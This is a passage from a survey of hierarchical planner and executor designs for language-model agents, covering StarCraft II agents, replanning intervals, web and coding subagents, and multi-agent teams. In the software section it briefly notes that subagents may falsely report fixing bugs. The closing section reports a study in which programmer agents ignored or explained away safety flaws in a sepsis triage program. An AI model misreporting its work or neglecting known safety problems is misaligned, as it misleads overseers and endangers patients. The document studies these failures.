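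This is the tactical half of the factorised policy, except that the plan affects JEV's choice in two ways. JEV reads the plan, and code uses it to remove commands from the list. The removal works even if the text has no effect on JEV. Leenders and colleagues' executor had no such constraint on its posture commands.

The code solves the saving problem by reserving resources. In one game against Lv7, a plan that took effect at 1:34 included a second base at around 19 workers. The code held back less important purchases, and at 2:56 the player had 400 minerals. The Nexus appeared on the list, and JEV chose it in 0.39 seconds. By then there were 22 workers, so the order came a little later than planned. Urgent needs, such as defending the base against an attack, can override a reservation.

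The plan also has to keep an army from turning back too easily. Suppose an army attacks whenever its size is at least 44 supply, the game's measure of how much room units take up, and retreats otherwise. If it sets out at exactly 44 and loses one zealot, which counts for 2, it turns around. One new zealot at home sends it out again. In the Lv7 game, the plan set a threshold of 44 for starting an attack and 26 for ending it, so an army of 44 could lose nine zealots and keep fighting. The plan also kept the army attacking or retreating for at least 30 seconds before switching.

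When JEV played alone, it gave six orders to attack and seven to retreat. Five times, it reversed an attack within two seconds. No such reversal occurred in any of the four games that the two models won together.

GPT-6 took a median of 27.6 seconds to write a plan for a full game. The game continues during this time, so JEV follows an outdated plan until the new one arrives. JEV also keeps the old plan if a request fails or the new plan does not pass the check.

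### What the planner changed

The two models played five full games as Protoss against Zerg, all on one map.

| Opponent | Result | Length of game | Model cost (USD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv5 | won | 13:28 | 4.52 |
| Lv6 | won | 10:49 | 3.01 |
| Lv7 | won | 12:48 | 2.83 |
| Lv7 | won | 15:55 | 4.48 |
| Lv8 | lost | 10:14 | 3.01 |

In the four games the agent won, JEV's median response time was 0.422 seconds and the average cost was $3.71. GPT-6 accounted for 96% of that cost, although it answered only about once a minute. Against Lv8, which cheats, the agent never attacked, and at five minutes its army was worth 900 compared with the opponent's 1,525.

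Two wins against Lv7 are weak evidence of how often the agent would win. An agent with a true win rate of 25% would win both games about one time in sixteen. HIMA won 82% of 50 games against Lv7 with the same races, which is much stronger evidence that language models can beat this opponent.

Ma and colleagues also state that they did not isolate the planner's effect. JEV faced a different opponent when it played without the planner, and the researchers improved the command descriptions and the code that carries out commands before testing JEV with the planner. The lists also changed, since JEV bought 17 sentries, a support unit, when it played alone, and the later lists never offered them. The researchers propose running the same code from the same starting conditions with and without the planner, then testing reservations and stable army orders separately.

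Another useful comparison would replace GPT-6 with a few fixed rules, such as saving for a Nexus at 19 workers, which would solve the saving problem. If the agent won as many games with these rules, the improvement would come from making a commitment binding, and GPT-6's judgement about which commitment to make would matter less.

In separate tests of unit control, JEV fought three battles on each of 35 maps. These battles pause until every unit has an order. GPT-6 wrote one plan for each map, and with these plans JEV destroyed an average of 37.69% of enemy units, up from 16.50% without them. Wins rose only from 3 to 7 out of 105, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

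The plans did little to improve decisions that depend on exact timing. JEV nearly always fired when a weapon was ready and an enemy was in range. But a unit should usually step away from enemies that fight hand to hand while its weapon recharges, and JEV's units did this in only 63 of the 930 decisions where they had room to.

Healing failed for a different reason. JEV chooses for each unit separately, so several healers often picked the same patient, and the game rejected 500 of their orders. A shared plan sets the healers' general task, but they also need a way to divide the wounded among themselves.

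### Acting on old information

A plan in JEV-Star is already about 28 seconds old when it takes effect. If it stays in force for a minute, JEV ends up acting on information almost 90 seconds old. That matters little for the decision to build a second base, but an enemy army can cross the map in that time. GPT-6 therefore sets goals and thresholds, and JEV uses the latest summary to decide how to act on them.

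In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested agents without a fast level in three small games: crossing a busy road, playing Snake, and cooking with a partner. Each game advances one step after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the model has finished thinking. The slow model, DeepSeek R1, writes a series of moves, and the agent carries them out.

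This agent scored 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 with 32,000 tokens per step, but 0.05 with 4,000. In one game of Snake, the model worked out a good route from a position the snake had already left, and following that route drove the snake into a wall.

Wen and colleagues then ran a faster model, DeepSeek V3, alongside the slow one. At each step, the fast model picks a move from the latest position and the slow model's reasoning so far. This combination scored 0.90 at the slowest pace and 0.58 at the fastest. As the games became harder, the fast model's score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 when it ran alone, but only from 0.88 to 0.50 when it ran with the slow model.

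The combination also did best in a test that used a real clock, but each step lasted six minutes because DeepSeek's service took that long to produce 8,000 tokens. StarCraft advances 8,640 frames in that time.

Reading the slow model's unfinished reasoning gives the fast model newer advice than waiting for a complete plan, but that advice may include an option that the slow model later rejects. In JEV-Star, the fast model receives only finished plans that have passed a check, so the advice is more reliable but older.

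A single model can also learn to handle the delay. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model (4 billion parameters) on Snake and Frogger, another road-crossing game. They changed the training in three stages. First, they let the game run while the model was thinking. Next, they inserted each new position into the model's reasoning as it appeared, so that the model could revise its decision partway through. The last change was to start with a slow game and gradually speed it up. The table gives the scores on familiar Snake tasks by the number of tokens the model could write per step.

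| Training | 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Game keeps running | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| New positions during reasoning as well | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradually faster game as well | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The new positions helped most when the model had enough time to use them. At the two faster speeds, most of the later gain came from starting slowly.

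The fully trained model clearly beat a two-model agent of the kind Wen and colleagues designed. But Schneider and colleagues built that agent from a model they had trained in games that wait for each move, so it had never practised under time pressure. The comparison shows that such practice matters a great deal, but not how a two-model agent would do if both its models had the same practice.

Planners can also allow for the delay in advance. *HIPC* (2026) describes a humanoid robot whose planner produces a new movement twice a second, while its controller adjusts the body 50 times a second. The controller follows the old movement until the new one arrives. By then the robot has moved, so the planner starts the new movement from where it expects the robot to be when the controller switches to it.

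A StarCraft planner could do this for its own economy. If minerals come in at ten a second and a plan takes effect 28 seconds later, the planner could count on about 280 more minerals, minus any spending already under way. The enemy's army is much harder to predict. *AgenticCache* (2026) points out that a plan the model prepares while the previous plan is running may be invalid when it arrives, and the agent then has to plan again. It instead stores recurring plan patterns and reuses them without calling the model. This saves time in familiar situations, but a new situation still requires a new plan.

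### Three agents with separate clocks

*STRATA*, the Red Alert system introduced above, runs three language-model agents at different speeds. The strategic agent receives the state of the economy and technology, the total strength of the army and the pressure from the opponent. The logistics agent receives details such as cash, production queues and damaged buildings, and the tactical agent only its local situation. An agent r starts a new decision at time t if either of these conditions holds:

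- t − τ_r ≥ Δ_r, where τ_r is the time of its last decision and Δ_r is its regular interval.
- The agent is the logistics or tactical agent, and it has received a new directive.

Each agent can have only one request in progress. While it waits for the answer, its previous output stays in force, and the game and the other agents continue. If the strategic agent is still waiting when an attack begins, the tactical agent can respond under the old directive.

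A change of strategy therefore reaches the soldiers only after the strategic agent has finished its directive and the tactical agent has turned it into a plan. If the tactical agent is still working on an earlier request, it has to finish that first. The rule also has no trigger for events in the game, so a surprise attack cannot bring forward the strategic agent's next decision. JEV-Star, by contrast, checks at relevant events whether it needs a new plan.

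*STRATA* also revises its strategic advice between games. A review agent looks for strategic lessons in the record of each finished game. A new lesson starts as a candidate and becomes an experience card if later games support it. The card describes a situation, which actions to favour there and how strongly. The review agent can narrow a card or lower its weight in response to counterexamples.

The first cards covered basic problems such as slow early production and badly timed counterattacks. Some early advice was too general, such as a rule to attack whenever the technology was complete. Over 80 games, the review agent made 14 revisions to nine cards and ended with 16 cards. During a game, the strategic agent receives the cards with the highest product of fit to the situation, weight and confidence.

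The review agent then continued learning separately against two other opponents, one that attacks early and one that mostly defends. Against the early attacker, the factories stood idle for long periods in seven of ten games for lack of cash. Against the defender, the agent left cash unspent in the middle or late game in seven of ten games. An agent can therefore save too much, and the right amount depends on the opponent.

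One card changed accordingly. Against the defender, once there is a second refinery, it recommends building vehicles while cash is above 1,500 and stopping near 800. The gap between these numbers prevents constant switching, as the gap between 44 and 26 did for JEV-Star's army. These two experiments compared the cards that the system learned, not its win rates.

The test described earlier, in which the cards raised wins from three of ten to all ten, used a third, more balanced opponent. If the cards made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.003). That calculation treats the games as independent, although they shared a map and a random seed. Both versions used the same clocks, so the result does not measure the benefit of letting agents run at different speeds.

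### How long to keep a plan

A short commitment interval can make an agent dither, and a long one leaves it following an outdated plan. A simple model shows how the two costs balance. Suppose that each new plan costs c, including the work that the agent abandons halfway. Suppose also that a plan loses value steadily, so that for each second of its age the agent loses d per second. If the planner takes L seconds to answer and the agent replaces its plan every T seconds, the plan's average age is L + T/2. The average cost per second is then

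c/T + d · (L + T/2)

This is lowest when T = √(2c/d). If plans lose value four times as fast, the agent should replace them twice as often. The delay L makes every plan worse but does not change the best interval.

In JEV-Star, L is about 28 seconds and T about 60, so the plan in use is on average 58 seconds old. Planning twice as often would reduce that to 43 seconds but roughly double GPT-6's cost of $3.56 per game. A planner that responded twice as fast would reduce it to 44 seconds without extra calls.

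The model fits the earlier results from microRTS, where one version of Puppet Search did better on large maps when it kept its plans, and another did better on the smallest map when it replanned constantly.

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, tested how often a model should plan in Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.343 when it never wrote a plan, 0.379 when it wrote one every four steps and 0.349 when it wrote one at every step. Planning at every step also used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps. The game pauses until the model responds, so slow answers cannot explain the lower score from planning at every step.

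A second task suggests a reason. The model had to find its way through a network of points while seeing only those nearby. When it planned at every step, it returned to the point it had just left more often, and reached the target less often, than when it planned at moderate intervals. Frequent planning apparently made it keep changing its plan.

The best interval also depends on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the same task with almost no planning, perhaps because the task was too easy for it to need a plan.

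Paglieri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to decide at each step whether to write a new plan, instead of replanning at a fixed interval. It scored 0.387 in Crafter, slightly more than the best result of the much larger model, and used 85% fewer tokens. A plan can be useful even if the agent never completes it. According to another language model that judged the games, the agent finished only 20% of its plans within 15 steps and replaced a further 41% for good reasons, such as meeting a monster.

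Other experiments favour planning at every step. In *PilotRL* (2025), an agent followed instructions in a simple grid world. Its success rate was highest when it replanned at every step and dropped by 14.96% when it replanned every five steps. It also took longer routes when it replanned less often. However, the agent had been trained to update its plan at every step, so the longer intervals may have put it at a disadvantage.

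*Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026) found a larger effect in a simulation of pushing a block across a flat surface. The controller solved an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step and 12.9 when it replanned every six steps.

These results are compatible with those from Crafter. A controller that pushes a block has the same target each time it plans, so a new plan mainly corrects for where the block has moved. A language model that writes a new plan may also choose a different goal, which wastes the work done toward the old one. An agent can avoid much of this waste by updating the details often and the goal rarely, as when JEV acts every second under a plan that lasts a minute.

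Hidden information makes the choice harder because a long plan has to rely on guesses. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models look for a coin in a nine-room building without showing them how the rooms were connected. Cautious agents planned only as far as they had seen, while bold agents guessed the missing connections, planned all the way to the coin and tried again when a move failed.

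Both kinds of agent found the coin about equally often, but the bold ones made many more failed moves. The bold agents needed about 40% fewer calls to the model when they had accurate statistics about the building, such as that one room is usually west of another. Without the statistics, they saved few calls. Huang and colleagues found that the models treated these probabilities almost as facts. An agent in this test can try again after a failed move, but a StarCraft army that attacks because the enemy usually has no aircraft at that stage may not get another chance if that assumption is wrong.

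### Events that should change the plan

The formula for the best interval assumes that plans lose value gradually. But a plan to fight with zealots can become useless the moment a scout sees enemy aircraft, and waiting for the next scheduled update would waste time. Agents therefore also replan after certain events, and most designs limit how often they can do so.

| System | Usual time for a new plan | Events that bring it forward | Protection against constant replanning |
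|---|---|---|---|
| JEV-Star | about every 60 seconds of game time | relevant events in the game | each plan has a minimum duration |
| *STRATA* | a fixed interval for each agent | a new directive, for the two lower agents | one request at a time for each agent |

*SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the events that trigger early replanning in a turn-based game modelled on Civilization. The agent normally sets new goals every six turns. It sets them early if enemy soldiers appear within four squares of a city, if it loses a city or if it meets a new opponent. After an emergency, five turns must pass before another can interrupt the schedule.

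The agent also writes separate instructions for areas such as city production and the army, so an attack can change the army's orders while the cities continue with their buildings. Jin and colleagues say that urgent threats tend to crowd out slow investments when one model plans everything together.

In a test without the goal cycle, the agent's average score over ten games fell from 60.7 to 45.1, the number of technologies from 13.4 to 5.9 and the number of buildings from 16.3 to 5.9. The agent dropped research halfway and switched production before buildings were complete. Its military strength did not fall, so it could still react to threats. This is the saving problem again, in a turn-based game. But removing the cycle also removed a regular review of what had gone well or badly, so the loss of lasting goals may not explain the whole decline.

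An agent can also replan when someone else's behaviour contradicts what it expected. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Overcooked, a cooking game for two players. The agent estimates what its partner is doing, such as fetching onions, and chooses a task that complements it. It then calculates how probable the partner's latest moves would be if the estimate were right. For example, if a partner who is fetching onions would step away from them only 10% of the time, two such steps in a row have a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which suggests that the partner has changed tasks.

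A low probability makes the agent interrupt its own task only if the earlier estimate was stable and confident and enough time has passed since the last interruption. Simpler rules, such as replanning at regular intervals, could earn similar rewards only by replanning more than 100 times per game, roughly a hundred times as often as this agent did.

Goel and colleagues also describe agents that recognise a partner's new task but continue with their own outdated one. Giving the planner new information is therefore not enough if nothing interrupts the current task.

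This method would be harder to use against an opponent in StarCraft, who hides most moves and can fake others, than with a cooking partner who acts in full view and has no reason to mislead anyone. The opponent could also exploit any fixed trigger. For example, Bakuryu's zerglings, which drew Skynet's zealots and workers into a useless chase, would set off a rule that replans whenever enemies come near a base. A minimum wait between emergencies limits the damage but delays the response if a real attack follows the feint.

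## Planner and executor agents in software, web and research work

Slow planning does less harm in office work than in StarCraft. A codebase stays the same while a language model thinks, unless another programmer or agent is editing it, and usually nobody is trying to make the plan fail. But an agent can still run out of money, lose track of its plan or get individual steps wrong. Many designs therefore divide the work between a planner and an executor, or between a lead agent and *subagents*, separate runs of a model that each do one part of the task and report back.

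The decisions correspond roughly to those in the game:

| StarCraft II | Software, web or research task |
|---|---|
| spending minerals and gas | spending tokens, money and time |
| choosing how many workers and soldiers to train | choosing how many agents to run |
| sending an army to a place | assigning a subtask to an agent |
| scouting | searching the code or the web |
| moving and shooting | running a tool, clicking a link or editing a file |

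Like a StarCraft worker, a subagent uses resources before it produces anything, because it must first read background that the lead agent already has.

Other parts of the comparison fit less well. StarCraft has a fixed set of commands and rejects illegal ones, while an agent with a command line can write and run any program, so no designer can list all its macro-actions. A StarCraft player can also see whether a Gateway is finished, but a subagent may report that it has fixed a bug when it hasn't, so the lead agent has to spend part of its budget on checking. But an agent can test a change on a copy of the code and discard the copy if the change fails. StarCraft players can't undo their moves this way, and agents can't undo actions such as sending an email.

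### One feature from plan to repair

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example in *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026). Its programming agent, Claude Code, is adding a feature to a large body of code, and also has to trace how an existing service checks users' identities and find a shared function for dates. Everything it reads stays in its *context window*, the text a model takes into account when it writes. The accumulated text makes its answers slower and more expensive.

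Suppose the feature lets customers move an appointment. The work might go like this:

1. The lead agent plans to look up the identity check and the date function, change the database, write the new page and run the tests. It keeps some of its token budget for repairs.
2. It gives each search to a subagent, since neither depends on the other, and specifies what each should return.
3. While they search, the lead agent changes the database. One subagent reads forty files and returns a single paragraph.
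4. The lead agent writes the page and runs the tests. One test fails because the date function assumes that everyone is in the same time zone, which the second subagent's report left out.
5. The lead agent adds a step for converting time zones and rewrites part of the page. It keeps the database change, which the new plan still needs.

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes Claude Code as having a lead agent that gives instructions to subagents and also performs many of the searches, edits and test runs itself. The instructions are directives, and the searches, edits and test runs are tactical actions. Because the lead agent works at both levels, the boundary between them is looser than in most StarCraft programs.

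Because the subagent read the forty files, the lead agent didn't have to hold them all in its context. Garg (2026) argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax* that this, more than speed, is the main value of a subagent. The argument is based on one incident in Garg's own programming, but in a larger experiment described below, a clean context also helped.

The missing time zone illustrates a problem that Anthropic describes in *Multi-agent coordination patterns*. Important details often disappear after several handoffs, because subagents can share information only through the lead agent. If one subagent finds a security flaw that affects another's work, the lead agent has to notice the connection and pass it on. Anthropic also warns that an agent told only to check whether a result is good will approve almost anything. The failing test in step 4 worked as a check because it had a definite criterion.

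### A trained planner and executor for the web

In *Plan-and-Act*, Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained two language models, a planner and an executor, to carry out tasks on websites. Given the request "Follow the top contributor of this GitHub project", the planner writes two steps: go to the Contributors section, then identify and follow the top contributor. The executor receives the plan and the page's HTML and turns each step into clicks and typing.

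Records of people or agents using websites contain actions but no plans, so the researchers had to create plans for training:

1. A language model wrote new requests similar to those in an existing training set. A web agent attempted them, and another model judged which attempts had succeeded. This produced 923 examples for training.
2. GPT-4o (2024) read the successful attempts and worked out a plan for each, noting which actions belonged to which step. Plans that it wrote without such a record often did not match how the website worked.
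3. A successful attempt contains about eight actions but only one plan, so the planner had far less to learn from than the executor. GPT-4o therefore wrote 10,000 more requests with plans, using the earlier ones as examples.
4. The researchers looked at where the planner failed and had GPT-4o write another 5,000 plans for similar tasks.

They then trained separate copies of Llama 3.3 70B (2024) as planner and executor and tested them on WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks on copies of sites such as Reddit, a map service and an online shop. The table gives success rates in percent. Each row from the third on adds something to the planner in the row above, and the last row adds written reasoning to the executor as well.

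| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 37.0 |
| Untrained | 14.2 | 23.6 |
| Trained on the existing training set | 22.4 | 20.6 |
| With plans from successful attempts | 24.2 | 30.3 |
| With 10,000 more plans | 27.1 | 39.4 |
| With 5,000 plans aimed at failures | 29.6 | 43.6 |
| With a new plan after every action | 44.2 | 53.9 |
| With written reasoning before plans and actions | – | 57.6 |

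The table varies the planner and the executor separately, and it shows that both limited the agent. With the trained executor, replacing the untrained planner with the best planner that writes only one plan raised the success rate by 20 points. With that best planner, training the executor raised the rate by 14 points. The trained executor did much better alone than with the untrained planner, and Erdogan and colleagues think this is because plans unsuited to the websites confused it.

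The evidence for having two levels at all is less clear. With a single plan per task, the best planner-executor pair solved about 72 of the 165 tasks, compared with 61 for the trained executor alone. Chance could produce a gap of that size, and the pair had also learned from 15,000 extra plans. WebRL, an agent trained by reinforcement learning without a separate planner, had solved about 81 of the same tasks (49.1%). WebRL also made the attempts in step 1, so the two-level agent learned partly from a single-level one.

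The planner and executor outperformed WebRL only when the planner wrote a new plan after every action. Each new plan can include what the executor has just found, such as the top contributor's name, so the plan also serves as a memory. But an eight-action task then needs sixteen model calls instead of nine, and each plan guides only one action. Used this way, the planner works much like an extra round of reasoning before each action. A single agent that updates a written summary and plan before every action would be a useful comparison, because it would do the same extra reasoning without a second model.

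### Credit for a message and for its words

Erdogan and colleagues trained their models to imitate examples. Reinforcement learning is harder for an agent that acts over many messages, since the reward may come only at the end. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and Kumar, 2024) addresses this by learning at two levels. The upper level evaluates whole messages, and the lower level learns to choose the tokens within each one.

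Let s be the conversation so far, u the next message, r the reward that follows it and s′ the conversation after the reply. The upper level is a *critic*, a network that estimates the total future reward Q(s, u) from sending that message. It learns by moving this estimate toward

r + γ · V(s′)

where V(s′) is the average of Q over the messages the model might send next, and γ is the discount. The advantage of a message, A(s, u) = Q(s, u) − V(s), measures how much better it is than the model's usual message at that point. The lower level then changes the model's parameters in the direction

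A(s, u) · Σ_i ∇ log π(u_i | s, u_1 … u_{i−1})

where u_i is the i-th token of the message.

One of the test tasks was Twenty Questions, in which the model asks yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden object. If a game has 20 questions of ten tokens each, a method that works only with tokens has to spread one result over 200 choices, while the critic spreads it over only the 20 questions. If the model's usual question at some point leads to an expected reward of 0.40 and the one it asked leads to 0.55, all ten tokens of the question it asked receive an advantage of 0.15.

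The critic can also learn from stored conversations that earlier versions of the model produced. Zhou and colleagues reported that ArCHer needed about a hundredth as many samples as earlier methods that learn only from fresh conversations. The researchers mostly used GPT-2 (2019), a tiny model by current standards.

ArCHer assigns credit at two levels but has no strategic level in the sense used for StarCraft. It treats each message as one large action, and its critic does not specify what the model should do over the next several messages. HiPER and Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues' version of it, both described earlier, added a strategic level in 2026 with subgoals that can last several turns.

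### Lead agents at work

Anthropic's Research feature, which answers questions by searching the web, was an early commercial system with a lead agent. According to *How we built our multi agent research system* (2025), the lead agent plans its approach, saves the plan outside its context window and starts subagents that search in parallel. Each subagent returns only its most important findings. The lead agent then decides whether to search further or write the answer.

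Some early versions of Anthropic's system started fifty subagents for a simple question, and some subagents duplicated each other's searches because their instructions were vague. Anthropic added rules for how much effort to put into each question and had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format and clear limits.

A system with Claude Opus 4 (2025) as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) as subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. This is a relative gain, so if a single agent scored 40%, the team would score 76%. Anthropic also reported that single agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and teams about fifteen times as many. The team therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent normally would, and part of the gain may come from the extra searching. The system did best on questions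 with many independent parts, such as finding the board members of a long list of companies.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how, in 2026, a much larger team of agents rewrote the theorem's proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The agents shared a graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of what was done. With the graph, dozens of agents and one researcher finished in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens.

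*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports a second run without the graph or the researcher. One lead agent directed 999 helpers. The lead was told to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were told to expect work from the lead and ask if a task was unclear. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes in a common database. They finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first run, and produced a proof a seventh as long.

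Besides its organisation, this second run had the advantages of an early version of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2 (2026), and 47 lemmas that the first team had proved. Martin does not compare the team with one that had no lead. Lean also solved the problem of unreliable reports, since it rejects a faulty proof whatever the helper says about it, but few tasks outside mathematics have such a strong check.

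Large teams can also do without a lead agent. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini describes sixteen agents that each chose its own next problem. They wrote a 100,000-line program that translates C code into machine instructions and can build the core of the Linux operating system. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. Tests against existing software gave the agents a common measure of progress. A clear goal and a good test can apparently replace some of the direction a lead agent would provide.

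Companies also disagree about which level needs the better model. In October 2025, Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quoted a Claude Code manager describing an option to plan with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and carry out the plan with the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes the reverse at Spiral, a writing service, where a Haiku model takes the request and asks questions, and stronger Opus models write the drafts. Both choices make sense if the harder decisions come during planning in a programming task and during drafting in a writing task. Neither account reports a test of the opposite arrangement.

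### One agent or several at the same cost

A team of agents usually costs more to run than a single agent, so a fair test has to give both the same budget. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Zhang (2026) compared a single agent with a main agent that delegates to subagents, at equal time and at equal cost. Each task was to build a whole program from a description, and some tasks also supplied a finished version of the program that the agent could run but not copy.

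On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests that the program passed by only 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost. They helped more on hard tasks, and Zhang found evidence for three reasons:

- Teams check more. When Zhang added one sentence telling a single agent with GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) to try out the finished program first, it recovered most of the team's advantage on hard tasks at a fraction of the cost. The advantage was smaller with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol (2026), which checks its own work more.
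- Subagents start with an empty context. In long runs, a single agent that regularly began a new session made faster early progress than one that continued the same conversation.
- Teams write more modular code, with more files and shorter functions, which is closer to how the original programmers had written it.

A single agent can get the first two benefits without a second level. Similarly, Nachum and colleagues found that flat agents controlling robots matched most of a hierarchy's results once they explored in the same way. The trend from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol suggests that some reasons for using subagents will disappear as models improve. A smaller test with Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) showed similar patterns.

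*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, design and test, while keeping the tools, prompts and computing budget comparable. The agents in a team either had a central coordinator, talked directly to each other, combined the two, or worked separately. How well a team did depended on whether its form of coordination suited the structure of the task, and a poor match made performance worse. Better models did better under all five designs.

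*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looked for the most efficient number of agents for building web applications. The tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents. This does not mean that eight agents are cheaper than one. Suppose the work itself takes W tokens, which n agents share equally, and each agent also spends c tokens on coordinating with every other agent. Each agent then uses

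W/n + c · (n − 1)

tokens. This is lowest at n = √(W/c), which equals 8 if W is 64 times c. Eight agents together then use 64c + 56c = 120c tokens, while a single agent would use 64c. The team has nearly doubled the bill, and it is worth having only if it finishes sooner or does better work.

By October 2026, Anthropic was advising some customers to use fewer subagents. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) recommends considering a single agent that loads instructions and tools only when it needs them. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German news report on the article, describes companies whose agents mirrored their organisation charts, with separate subagents for invoices, shipping and returns. The subagents lost details when they handed off work, and each team improved its own subagent while nobody measured the overall result. Dietterich's robot had the same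 problem when it took the nearest door and made the whole trip longer. One unnamed customer measured about twice the speed after moving to a single agent, though this is Anthropic's account of its own customers, not a controlled test.

This advice is compatible with the success of the Research feature. Subagents can look up different companies' board members independently, so they need to share very little information. But handling a customer's return may depend on both the invoice and the delivery, and if the work is split between agents, information can be lost at each handoff.

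### Executing a given plan

A good plan can still fail in the execution. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) isolates this problem by giving the model both the plan and the knowledge it needs, so that it only has to carry out a long series of simple steps. If each step succeeds with probability p and errors are independent, the model completes n steps without error with probability p^n. The number of steps it can complete half the time is then

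n = ln 0.5 / ln p

which is about 69 for p = 0.99 and about 693 for p = 0.999. An improvement of less than one percentage point on a single step therefore makes the achievable task ten times as long. This is why small gains on short tests can be misleading. A check that catches and repairs nine out of ten errors would have the same effect as the better model.

Errors were not independent in the experiments. Accuracy per step fell during the task, partly because models made more mistakes when their context contained their earlier ones. Larger models completed more steps but still had this weakness, while models that reason before answering largely avoided it. The models were from 2025 or earlier. Zhang's result with fresh sessions fits this explanation, although starting a new session also removes a lot of irrelevant text.

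An executor also needs to agree with the planner about the situation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, tested this mainly with two kinds of grid puzzle, pushing boxes to marked squares and following instructions in small rooms. The puzzles have no opponent and change only when the agent acts, so in that respect they resemble office tasks more than StarCraft. The planner and the executor each filled in the same short form about the current state of the puzzle, including details such as whether a door was open. A program compared the forms and counted a mismatch if any answer differed.

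In 85% of failed runs, the planner and executor disagreed about the position at least once. The executor departed from its subgoal in 31%, and a lack of planning or execution skill accounted for 8%. A run can belong to more than one group. The disagreements appeared even when both roles used the same model. With screenshots, two copies of Claude Opus 5 (2026) disagreed at 26.5% of handoffs, and two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol at 41.6%. With text descriptions, the rates fell to 9.6% and 2.5%.

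A long run offers many chances to disagree, so these figures alone do not prove that mismatches cause failures. The researchers therefore kept the picture, the subgoal and the executor the same and added correct facts about the position. When subgoals were impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol returned them to the planner 0.4% of the time without the facts and 94.5% of the time with them. When subgoals were possible, the facts raised Qwen3-VL 8B's (2025) share of useful first moves from 32% to 81%. Random facts and other added text had little effect.

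The form also led the researchers to a remedy, *ConPAct*, in which the program shows both models where their answers conflict and lets them discuss it before the next move. On the small-room puzzles, with GPT-5.6 Terra (2026) as the executor, the success rate was 31.4% without a planner, 38.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner, and 54.4% when the two also resolved their disagreements. Sol is the stronger model, so the first increase may not be due only to having two roles. The second increase, about twice as large, shows the benefit of resolving disagreements, though some of it may come from the extra reasoning this requires.

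Measuring only whether the executor followed the plan would have missed most of the mismatches. Among runs in which the executor pursued every subgoal, 83% still contained one. For example, an executor can push a box toward the right square, as planned, but get it stuck because it has misjudged the box's position by one column.

### Problems that no agent checks

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studies a failure that can occur even when every agent does its assigned part. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient.

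No program can meet both targets. The test set has 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so a program has to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95%. Even with no false alarms, the average cost per patient is (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between cost and safety, which the researchers measured as the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

In one version, a single agent did the whole job. In another, a project manager agent divided it into eight modules and gave each to a separate programmer agent. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model, and the researchers ran each combination about thirty times. With Mythos Preview (2026), the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 (2026) and 35 with Opus 4.6 (2026), but only 1 with Sonnet 4.6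 (2026) and 5 with Opus 4.1 (2025).

A second task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So better models did not reliably make safer teams, and results on one task did not predict results on the other.

Another language model read the records of the sepsis runs to check whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it missed patients and tried to fix it. Teams with Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. Programmers who noticed a problem outside their own module more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Srinivasan and colleagues call this *diffusion of responsibility*. Users often want agents to stay within an assigned task, but here no agent's task included the safety of the whole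 program.

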